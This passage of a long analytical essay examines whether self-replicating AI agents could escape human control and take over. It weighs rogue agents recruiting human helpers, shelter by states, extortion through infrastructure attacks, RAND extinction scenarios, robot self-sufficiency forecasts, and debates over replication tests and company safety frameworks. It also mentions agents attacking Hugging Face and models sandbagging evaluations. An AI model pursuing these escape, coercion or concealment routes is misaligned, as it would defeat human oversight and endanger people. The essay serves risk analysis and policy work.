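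Ngo's comparison seems right for anyone worried about disempowerment. An outlaw AI that spreads across computers still has to acquire influence over institutions, while a trusted AI may receive it as part of its job. But the two can help each other. A trusted AI that ran a cloud company's security could ignore rogue copies on the company's servers, and copies elsewhere could survive if the company replaced the trusted AI.

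### What happens when people learn whom they serve

A rogue agent might keep its human support even after people discovered what they were supporting. The existing cases suggest that this depends on what they discover and on who protects them.

Workers can quickly quit a small job when they discover who their hidden employer is. Rogers accepted $110 on RentAHuman to deliver flowers to Anthropic, but dropped the job after learning that it was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. The agent sent ten follow-up messages, to no effect. However, Rogers already knew that the site was meant for AI employers, and objected to the advertising.

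Larger deceptions can last for years. PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026) reports that North Korean operatives posing as ordinary remote workers got into more than 300 American companies between 2020 and 2024. When a Google adviser told one client that an employee was an impostor, the client asked whether he was "100 percent sure", because the employee was one of its best. Good work can evidently make people reluctant to believe a warning. The operatives brought in at least $6.8 million, or about $23,000 per company. An AI agent could cover its running costs with that much money, but it could not buy much power.

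Many people cooperate with an employer they know is an AI. Felix Johnson, one of Luna's two employees, was wary because of AI scams but took the job. Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm, where the staff openly disrespect it. Willison (2026), in *5th May 2026*, recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" for its odder purchases. They work for Mona but don't obey it blindly. They are probably more willing to work for an AI because a company backs their wages, an assurance that an outlaw AI could not offer.

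The users who campaigned for GPT-4o also knew that it was an AI, and cared about it partly for that reason. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. So the objection is weak if people learn only that they are dealing with an AI, but much stronger if they also learn that the police are looking for it and that helping it is a crime. A trusted AI does not face this problem, because its users already know what it is and have permission to work with it.

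A government could remove the legal risk by sheltering the agent. North Korea's operatives work for a state, so one who is exposed loses his job, but the organisation can keep operating. A government might similarly give a rogue agent chips, electricity and legal standing in return for hacking or weapons research. Other countries could then identify the agent but be unable to act against it without confronting its host.

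Shelter can be dangerous for the host. The Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leader after the attacks of September 2001 and lost power within three months. A host with nuclear weapons would be much harder to threaten, but it would have its own reasons to control the agent tightly. An agent under its host's control would no longer be rogue, even if it was still dangerous to everyone else. To become independent again, it would have to make its hosts unable or unwilling to switch it off, and no experiment or incident has yet shown an AI winning that kind of loyalty from people in power.

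## Power over the physical world without human help

An AI that could not rely on people's loyalty might try to manage without them. Computers control power stations, pipelines, factory robots and much other machinery, so an AI that is good at hacking can have physical effects. But it could do without people only if it could keep that machinery running as well as shut it down.

### Stopping machines, making threats and running an economy

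There are at least three kinds of physical power. Disruption means stopping a system that somebody else runs. Extortion means threatening disruption to get money, protection or obedience. Running an economy means keeping mines, factories, power stations and transport working, and replacing them as they wear out.

Disruption is by far the easiest form of physical power, and people have managed it without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, switched the equipment by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. The hackers could open circuit breakers remotely, but they had no way to repair a power line or fuel a generator.

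Extortion can gain an attacker more than damage alone, but usually not much authority. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for almost six days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, roughly half of which US investigators soon recovered. The criminals got some money but no say in running the pipeline or the country.

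Victims also become less willing to pay if they expect another demand next month, because backup equipment starts to look cheaper. A rogue AI that threatened to black out a country would also be threatening its own servers there, a difficulty that a criminal gang doesn't have.

An agent that could black out a city might therefore have no way to keep one supplied.

### What keeps the agents running

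A population of AI agents needs the same things as any other software, and people provide all of them:

| What the agents need | What people do | What would happen if people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deliver fuel, balance the grid, mend power lines | Most grids would probably fail within days or weeks |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and water supplies | Once the cooling failed, chips would overheat and switch off within minutes |
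| Repair | Replace broken chips, disks and cables | Computing power would shrink every year |
| New chips | Run the factories and service their machines | Nothing would replace the chips that failed |
| Materials | Mine, refine and ship them | Factories would stop when their stocks ran out |

Solar panels would help with only the top row of the table. Even if electricity and cooling never failed, a population whose chips broke at a hypothetical rate of 10% a year would lose half of them in under seven years and about 65% in ten.

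Making new chips is much harder than keeping old ones running. It requires mining quartz, refining it into silicon, slicing the silicon into wafers and etching circuits into them, using machines whose parts come from thousands of suppliers. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how hard it would be for AI to take this work over. Cotra is one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which setting stops a particular machine from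 going wrong, is in the workers' heads.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Both answers concern future systems. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it.

### Why an early collapse would end the agents too

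An AI that destroyed human society before it could replace the people who keep its power running would soon lose its electricity. Three RAND researchers considered an AI that spreads a deadly disease and concluded that the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

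Some writers on AI risk reply that a few surviving machines would be enough. An AI with one solar-powered chip and one robot it could control might scavenge parts, build more robots and start again. But the chip, the panel and the robot all come from long supply chains, and the robot's motors and batteries would wear out, possibly within months. The AI would have to rebuild a chip industry from ruins before its last machines failed. A vastly superhuman AI might find a way, but nothing current robots can do suggests how.

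This dependence would deter only an agent that plans ahead and wants to last. One that misjudged how much damage an attack would do, or that had a goal it could reach in a week, might cause a collapse anyway. That could be among the worst disasters in history, but any survivors would not be under an AI's control, because no AI would still be running.

### Three ways to kill everyone

The RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, set out in 2025 to find how an AI could cause human extinction. They left aside whether it would try and asked only whether it could succeed. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They tested it on three scenarios:

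- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. There are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.
- **Engineered disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The researchers could not rule out extinction here, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
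- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Carbon dioxide alone would not do it. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to get them manufactured on an industrial scale without international monitors noticing.

The heating scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to the study, the scenario is a true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

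In every scenario, the AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people so that they helped and did not discover what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintainers. The researchers concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these four things. They also thought that somebody might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

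The requirement to operate without maintainers is probably the furthest from being met. It matters because an AI would have to search for survivors on remote islands and in bunkers after the collapse, when nobody was repairing its satellites or delivering fuel. The study notes that an attacker could combine methods, which would lower the demands on each one. This would make the killing easier but would not solve the maintenance problem.

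### An AI that was in no hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied that the study overlooked how people normally take power, which seldom begins with killing everyone. In May 1940 the German air force made the Netherlands surrender by bombing Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants.

By this argument, an AI would take control first and could then cause human extinction later. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a pretext. It could also wait for centuries, since nobody would be able to stop it. The Observatory also objects that RAND had no good reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

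The reply is right about the likely order of events. An AI that rules people can make them maintain its machines, so it doesn't need to be able to survive without human help until it decides to get rid of people.

But the reply depends on the AI winning control first, which is the hard part. The Dutch surrendered to a German army that had already overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb more cities. Germany then governed largely through Dutch officials, with soldiers and police nearby to punish those who refused. A rogue AI with no forces of its own might frighten a government badly and still be unable to occupy any territory. The occupation ended after five years, when armies arrived from outside. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army to end its rule.

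### A botnet across the whole internet

Dario Amodei's September 2026 warning that AI might hijack the whole internet concerned a much nearer danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. The agents in that incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worried about a more capable swarm whose aims departed just as far from what its developers intended. He wrote that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to hijack the internet and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep rising after that if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

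Several security specialists rejected the prediction. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies, so there is no single system to seize. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people who make such predictions do not explain how they would come true. Amodei gave few specifics. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in a test, OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards.

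Probably the best objection comes from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, but a swarm of AI agents needs either a company's model, which the company can withdraw, or an open-weight model and the chips to run it. Lee called this dependence a "leash" that defenders never had on earlier botnets.

An agent could try to escape human control by stealing computing power, but most hijacked devices have very little. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had more than three million infected devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). If these devices were as powerful as the television boxes that Zhou and Freeman tested, three million of them would match about 60 H100 chips.

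John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, likewise told Gulf News that few places could host the smartest current models. He added that the fears would be more realistic with evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems, but Air and colleagues had already provided some such evidence.

The agents could do great damage without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by breaking into a few widely used software suppliers. This might look like the accident in 2024, when a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Amodei's figure for the damage is therefore easier to believe than his description of the event. Neither he nor his critics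 have shown what a swarm could keep control of once people started removing it.

### What people would and would not get back

Damage of $500 billion would be a very large loss, but it is less than half of one per cent of what the world economy produces in a year, which is more than $100 trillion. It would score about 79 on Stix and colleagues' logarithmic scale. That is far above the 62 that marks a national-level event, but the maximum score of 100 represents about 1,100 times as much damage.

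Some losses would be permanent. Patients might die while hospital systems were down, and data without a clean backup would be gone. Old devices that nobody can update might never be safe to connect again. Schools, hospitals and water treatment plants could also take years to repair their software and build defences.

But people would still have the power stations, farms and chip factories, and the skills to run them. They could wipe machines, build separate networks and operate some equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did. Governments would keep their legal authority and armies. Participants in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran asked for secure communications and backup systems, which would make this recovery much faster.

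The outcome could be permanent if the attack led to something else, such as a war started by a government that mistook the attack for an enemy's work. The agents might use the confusion to seize a developer's data centres and a model better than any the defenders had. They might also gain control of machines that can do physical work. In the scenario Smith and colleagues used, the AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

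### Robots in 2026

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control. The concern is highly capable robots that move easily, handle objects well and carry their own computers. An attacker would not need to build them because people would already have done so.

Such robots do not yet exist in useful numbers. Cotra says manufacturers produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are not very useful. She thinks their main weakness is poor control software, which better AI would fix. Google DeepMind has shown robots that cope with small changes in their surroundings, and she expects that technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years.

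Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many closely packed touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a prototype robot may need recharging after an hour or two and repair after a few days. AI's rapid progress at computer work does not directly make a robot's elbow motor last longer, though it may help engineers design a better one.

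He is also cautious because machines spread slowly even after they work. In 2020 he reported on small robots that delivered lunches around a university campus, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving taxis work well but will need years to replace most human drivers, because building factories and getting permits takes time.

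Lee also doubts that companies will try to remove people altogether. A machine bolted to the floor can often do most of a job cheaply if a person brings it parts and repairs it. Companies might automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and leave the rest to people indefinitely. That would make business sense, but an AI that wanted to manage without people would still have to take over the remaining work, which would be spread across the world's mines, warehouses and telephone poles.

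### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed as a milestone an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely if every human died. It would have to run the power stations, mines, chip factories and robots, and deal with whatever broke. She considered this plausible within five to ten years.

In the debate with Lee, Cotra put the chance at better than even within ten years. Lee put it at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds, including how many humanoid robots manufacturers make and what a robot costs to buy and repair.

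The number of robots an AI would need could change the timeline by several years. If 10,000 humanoid robots were produced this year, production doubled every year and none wore out, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and ten million after about ten years. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which fits her forecast if the doubling starts now and the robots become good enough in time. Reaching 100 million, the lower of the figures Lee mentions for replacing human workers, would take more than 13 years.

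A faster route might not require humanoid robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that something like this may be possible but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so forecasters have no production trend to extrapolate.

### Robots that build robots

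The growth rate could rise sharply once robots built more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides this process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, for example through phones with cameras. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines do the building.

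Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced any of them. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as well organised, and the number of manual workers might double as office jobs disappeared.

For the robot stage, the note estimates how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. The most recent doubling took six years. Forethought suggests about one year, on the basis of two calculations:

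- **From factories.** US manufacturing produces goods each year worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that went into new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Running day and night under better management could shorten this to a year or less.
- **From wages.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would do $240,000 worth of work, and if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories stretches this to between one and two years, and savings on human office work bring it back to about a year.

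Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, a stock that took a year to double at first would grow about a thousandfold in five and a half years. At today's pace, the same growth would take 60 years.

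Both calculations assume machines that can do every physical job as well as a person, which is exactly what Lee thinks is missing. They also say little about how long the machines last. If each robot's share of the work produces b new robots a year, and a robot lasts L years, the stock grows at this rate:

growth per year = b − 1/L

A stock of robots that doubles in one year without losses has a b of about 0.69. If the robots last ten years, the stock still doubles in 14 months. If they last only one year, it shrinks, because they wear out faster than they can replace themselves. The break-even lifetime is about 17 months. Early robots might well fall short of that in a mine or a foundry, so the motor problems and repair costs Lee complains about could decide whether the explosion happens.

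Companies and governments have strong reasons to build robot workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that a shortage of workers has always limited production, because people can't be manufactured. A guest on Rodriguez's podcast proposes converting car factories to make robots, as governments converted them to make weapons in wartime. Unskilled workers could build the robots at first, with a superintelligent AI coaching them by phone.

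None of this would be available to an agent hiding on neglected computers. It could not open a mine or order a chip factory without attracting attention, and it would need years of uninterrupted construction. An AI could realistically become self-sufficient only if people built the automated economy for their own purposes and then lost control of it. A rogue agent might wait for that, but the AI systems already running the factories would be much better placed to exploit it.

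### Ruling people without replacing them

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, which draws on Cotra's argument, treats self-sufficiency as a prerequisite for any durable AI takeover. In the debate with Lee, Cotra claims only that AI would seem to need self-sufficiency to drive humanity extinct. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, because an AI that intends to keep people alive can let them run the power stations.

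Human rulers have always depended on the people they rule for necessities such as food and, more recently, electricity, yet some dynasties have lasted for centuries. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do all the work. He hopes people would not put up with it.

Workers' ability to refuse would depend on how many of them the AI needed. If it needed tens of millions, it could easily replace anyone who quit, and only a very large strike would hurt it, which would be difficult to organise if the AI read everyone's messages. If it needed only a thousand, a much smaller strike could hurt it, but the AI could watch each worker, pay them extravagantly or threaten their families. Cotra considers this stage particularly important because a few thousand coerced or willing helpers might then be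 enough for a takeover.

A strike would also hurt the strikers, because the power stations that supply an AI's data centres supply hospitals and water pumps too. If AI had come to manage food deliveries, people might go hungry before the AI shut down. Passive loss of control could therefore last without any robots.

An AI that depends on people has to keep them working in every generation. If they had a 1% chance each year of organising a successful revolt, they would have a 63% chance of regaining control within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. Surveillance could make the annual chance much smaller, as could treating people well enough that few wanted to rebel. A self-sufficient AI could still face an armed uprising, but people could no longer defeat it just by stopping work.

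## Is replication a weak lower bound or a tripwire?

AI systems are probably years away from running an economy without people, but they can already copy themselves under test conditions. Developers and governments therefore have to decide what a replication test tells them long before any AI could disempower humanity. People who disagree about this are often answering different questions:

| Argument | Question it answers | Answer |
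|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | What does it prove if a model passes? | The model has one fairly ordinary ability, and disempowerment takes much more |
| Ruling out | What does it prove if a model clearly fails? | The model is unlikely to threaten humanity as an independent agent |
| Tripwire | When should people act? | As soon as a model can replicate, because later may be too late |

Someone could accept all three answers. A model that passes a replication test might be far from able to take over, and acting at that point might still be wise.

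### The lower-bound argument

Richard Ngo made the case for treating replication as a weak lower bound in the 2024 debate on rogue agents. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Replication takes ordinary skills, such as those needed to rent computing power.
2. The more plausible routes to catastrophe take much rarer skills, such as hacking at or above the level of human experts.
3. Researchers introduced replication tests as a benchmark, an easily measured stand-in for more dangerous abilities. They did not mean them to describe how a catastrophe would happen.
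4. So a model that passes has only cleared a low bar.

Ngo first said that most people could do the tasks involved in buying computing power. Another participant objected that an agent would need to be a decent, though not amazing, software engineer. Ngo accepted this but stood by the overall point. That was reasonable, since tens of millions of people write software for a living and the skill gives none of them power over humanity.

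A more serious problem with the first premise is that "replication" covers both easy and very hard tasks. Renting a server and installing a model is routine. Keeping hundreds of separate cells running while several governments search for them would take skill in computer security and secrecy that few people have. Ngo's premise is true of the routine tasks, but the people who fear replication most are usually thinking of the hard ones.

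AI systems do not acquire skills in the order people do, contrary to the second premise, which assumes that skills rare among people will also come late to AI. By 2026 agents could break into a real company's servers but still had trouble managing a café. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical, at a level few human experts could match. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

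So the gap in hacking skill that Ngo expected between replication and serious danger may already have closed, but the gaps in other abilities are still wide. No AI has shown that it can carry out a plan for months against capable opponents, win lasting loyalty from people in power, or keep its own machines running.

As evidence for the third premise, Ngo reported that another researcher regretted how much people had come to treat replication as a threat in itself. But the early documents are more mixed. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that systems able to replicate and adapt could have wide-reaching consequences that are hard to anticipate. In any case, a benchmark that researchers chose for convenience could still turn out to measure something dangerous.

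A benchmark also becomes less informative when developers train models on the same kind of task. Companies want agents that can rent servers and install software, so a model might now pass because it is good at routine computer administration. In 2023, when models could barely do such work, a pass would have suggested much broader ability.

### The tripwire argument

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, was more worried about what people could no longer do once such agents existed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

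1. Once an agent can pay for itself, copy itself and adapt to avoid removal, people cannot get rid of it at a price they would accept.
2. Time favours the agents, because the copies that survive become harder to remove and more capable.
3. There may be no convincing warning before that point.
4. So people should act before such agents exist, starting with an international treaty to stop them from spreading.

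In support of the first premise, Segerie pointed out that shutting down the internet would slowly starve cities, because deliveries depend on it. Restarting every cloud provider's machines would not be enough, since anyone could download the model and launch it again. Whether the premise holds depends mostly on whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear.

Segerie's 60% estimate of a gradual loss of control applies only to agents that can adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown, which no AI has shown it can do. In Segerie's view, early self-copying agents would probably be "very dumb", and people might well stop them if they caused too much disruption. If an agent that passes today's tests had a 10% chance of being fully adaptive, and posed no such risk otherwise, the estimate for that agent would be 6%.

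Ngo mainly replied that a problem isn't a catastrophe just because it is permanent. Segerie had described a rogue agent that people were stuck with forever as "pretty annoying" and likely to cause some deaths. Ngo thought this harm would be very small compared with the benefits of AI. The agent might become a bigger problem after an indefinite number of years, but Ngo didn't think this justified saying that the world was approaching a point of no return.

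The second premise depends on pace and selection, which make a rogue population more likely to survive than to catch up. Segerie later explained that open-source developers would unintentionally produce much of the improvement by finding better ways to shrink models and run them across many machines. They would have strong commercial reasons to do so whether or not any rogue agent existed. Evolution among the copies was not expected to produce most of the improvement.

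Ngo compared rogue agents to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. North Korea might cause trouble, but it would fall further behind as the race went on. If the two powers found the will to stop racing, they could also deal with North Korea. The comparison describes relative power well, but it is less reassuring about control, because North Korea built nuclear weapons even though the United States and China both opposed it.

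Segerie presented the third premise as the main uncertainty. Events since 2024 count against its strongest form, because the break-in at Hugging Face was a clear warning before any known agent had escaped permanently. But that warning was about poor containment and hacking, and another may not come before an agent learns to survive on its own.

By the end of the exchange, Segerie had conceded that some of the wording was too strong, but still argued that people need a red line before AI reaches human level, and that replication is one of the last available, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. An arbitrary line can still be useful. A speed limit of 50 is not much safer than one of 52, but drivers and police need to agree on a number.

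### How much early action is worth

A simple calculation shows which disagreements matter most. Let p be the chance that replicating AI leads to an irreversible disaster unless people act in time, and q the chance that a clearer warning of that disaster would come early enough to act on. Let L be the loss from the disaster and C the cost of strong action. For simplicity, assume that timely action always works.

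Acting now costs C. People who wait will pay C later if a disaster is coming and the warning arrives in time, and will lose L if it is coming and the warning does not. Waiting therefore costs pqC + p(1 − q)L on average, and acting now is better if:

C/L < p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With Segerie's figure of 60% for p and a 50% chance of a timely warning (q), acting now is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 43% as much as the disaster. A sceptic might put p at 1% and q at 90%, which lowers that threshold to about 0.1%.

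Even a 0.1% chance of permanently losing human control is a serious risk, so the sceptic has good reason to support cheap precautions, such as testing models and securing data centres, but perhaps not a long halt to AI development. Whether a later warning would come in time matters as much as how dangerous the agents are. Someone who thought disaster very likely could still sensibly wait if a clear and timely warning was almost certain.

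### The ruling-out argument

Failing a replication test may tell people more than passing one. In the 2024 debate, one participant agreed with Ngo that replication was not very worrying on its own, but thought that ruling it out was a natural way to rule out most direct danger. A fuller version of the argument is:

1. To threaten humanity as an independent agent, an AI has to survive outside human control.
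2. Surviving there takes at least the skills that replication tests measure.
3. Good tests can show that a model lacks those skills.
4. So a model that clearly fails is unlikely to threaten humanity as an independent agent.

Ngo accepted that ruling out replication ruled out most danger, because replication is such a low bar. An AI that can't replicate itself probably can't take permanent control either, but the ability to replicate is only weak evidence that an AI could take control.

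The words "as an independent agent" matter because an AI that is trusted inside an institution does not need to escape to pose a threat. Another participant had argued that an AI unable to avoid being shut down could not pose a threat, but agreed that this was too broad after someone replied that AI companies might give such a model wide access to their systems with few controls. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout, so a failed replication test would have been no reason to think them harmless.

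The second premise is weaker if people do the difficult parts for the AI. A thief could steal a model and keep it running, or a company could provide the money, servers and legal identity. One reader of Segerie's post expected companies to hand their AI more and more of the work of setting up new copies, because doing it by hand is a nuisance. The reader saw no obvious point at which to stop them, since each step would already have happened somewhere without causing alarm.

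Testing is also difficult, which bears on the third premise. A model may fail a test because its harness is poor, because it refuses to do anything that looks like hacking, or because it hides its abilities. OpenAI tries to reduce these problems by testing versions that rarely refuse, with the best harnesses available. It still treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since harnesses keep improving afterward.

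Suppose testers start with a 30% credence that a model can replicate, and their test never passes a model that cannot. How much a failure should reassure them depends on how often the test detects the ability when it is there:

| Chance that the test detects a real ability | Chance that a model that failed can replicate anyway |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% |

The last row could describe a model that often underperforms on purpose. Failing such a test is only weak evidence of safety.

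Testers can also confuse a score with the ability it measures. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, defined early signs of replication ability as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. A reader asked the company to reword this, because a model that scored 40% would lack the ability by definition, even if the testers had failed to get its best performance.

Developers use the ruling-out argument when they claim that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. According to miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, this is the simplest kind of safety argument, but it gets harder to sustain as models improve. METR relied mainly on this argument when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes was far below what METR thought rogue replication would need.

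Grey and Segerie describe the level needed as weeks of human work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from the 27 hours METR reported in November 2026, they will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months. By then, instead of arguing that their models can't replicate, developers of the best models may have to argue that the models wouldn't, or that safeguards would stop them.

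OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* agrees with both Ngo and the people who use tests to rule out danger. It says some tests can help show that a model has not reached a dangerous threshold, but that passing them does not prove the model has reached it. As a precaution, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

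### What a useful tripwire requires

For a test result to work as a tripwire, it has to meet at least four requirements:

- **Timing.** It comes while people can still prevent the harm.
- **Clarity.** People agree beforehand on what counts.
- **Reliability.** It rarely misses real danger, and false alarms are rare enough that people keep taking it seriously.
- **A fixed response.** Somebody has committed to a particular action and is able to carry it out.

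OpenAI built a small tripwire of this kind in 2026. Its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert if an AI seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they don't have to prove that the AI is dangerous before stopping it. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

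Replication does much worse on clarity. Between 2023 and 2026, models completed more and more of the steps, but each test had conditions, such as planted flaws or a lack of defenders, that gave good reason not to treat the result as real-world replication. People never all agreed that AI could replicate, so there was no obvious moment to act.

The developer of a closed model can run replication tests before releasing it, in time to act on the results. For an open-weight model, testing has to happen before the developer publishes the weights. The Qwen model that copied itself across three continents was already available to download when Air and colleagues tested it, so nobody could have recalled it even if everyone had treated the result as an alarm.

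Current tests are not very reliable as alarms, either. A model can pass by exploiting flaws that researchers left for it, and still be unable to survive a day on a well-run network. If governments treated every such pass as an emergency, they would probably soon stop taking the results seriously. But a realistic test is hard to run safely, so a more demanding test might come too late.

There is also no agreed response to an AI passing a replication test. One participant in the 2024 debate doubted that policymakers would understand why a pass was dangerous, since people copy files all the time. An official told that an AI can copy itself might dismiss the result unless somebody had already explained why it matters and what to do about it.

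OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold shows what agreeing on a response beforehand can achieve. The company's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at that level. It extended its monitoring and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model, and a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold on August 18. By early September it had begun releasing the model, according to Fortune (2026). The threshold led to quick and disruptive action, but the company that wanted to release the model also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

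Replication in general is a poor tripwire now, because models have already passed parts of the tests without triggering anything. A narrower test could work better. For example, researchers could put a model in a large isolated network with ordinary security, no planted flaws and a team trying to remove it. If the model kept copies of itself running for 30 days, its developer would have to keep the weights private and secure them better. The network would still imitate the internet imperfectly, but people would know what counted as a pass and what the developer had to do next.

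Most tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. An attempt to replicate without instructions would be more alarming. A model that tried this against its developer's wishes would have shown a tendency to escape control, even if the attempt failed. Developers could respond to one confirmed case without waiting to see whether a more capable model would succeed.

### The Beijing and Seoul statements and the EU code

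At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed on a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Read literally, this rules out the ability itself, even if an AI never uses it. Several models from 2026 have arguably crossed that line, but the statement was not binding and did not specify what should happen once a model crossed it.

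Governments used softer language at the AI summit in Seoul two months later. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognised that severe risks could come from AI able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by autonomously replicating and adapting without human permission. They also agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but set none for replication in their statement.

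The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four main risks from their most capable models, including loss of control. The code lists self-replication as a possible source of that risk, along with deception, self-improvement and several others. Companies define their own risk levels, so the code sets no test score that triggers a particular response.

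OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet this code. The framework's own list of sources of loss of control includes self-improvement and deception but not replication. However, the highest of its three loss-of-control tiers includes an example close to replication, a model that can acquire resources and expand while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except those on self-improvement.

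### What the companies changed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave replication an important place in their first safety frameworks. All three later reduced its role or removed it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed self-replication under "model autonomy", a category that also included self-improvement. A model that could profitably survive and replicate in the wild with little human direction would have reached the most severe level, at which OpenAI said it would stop development.

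In April 2025, OpenAI split the category. Self-improvement became one of three "Tracked Categories", for which the company sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. Replication became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies but does not tie to a threshold. OpenAI gave the reason that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. To be tracked, a risk has to meet five criteria:

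1. There is a plausible causal path to severe harm.
2. Tests can closely measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm is new, in that nobody could cause it in the same way without frontier AI.
5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

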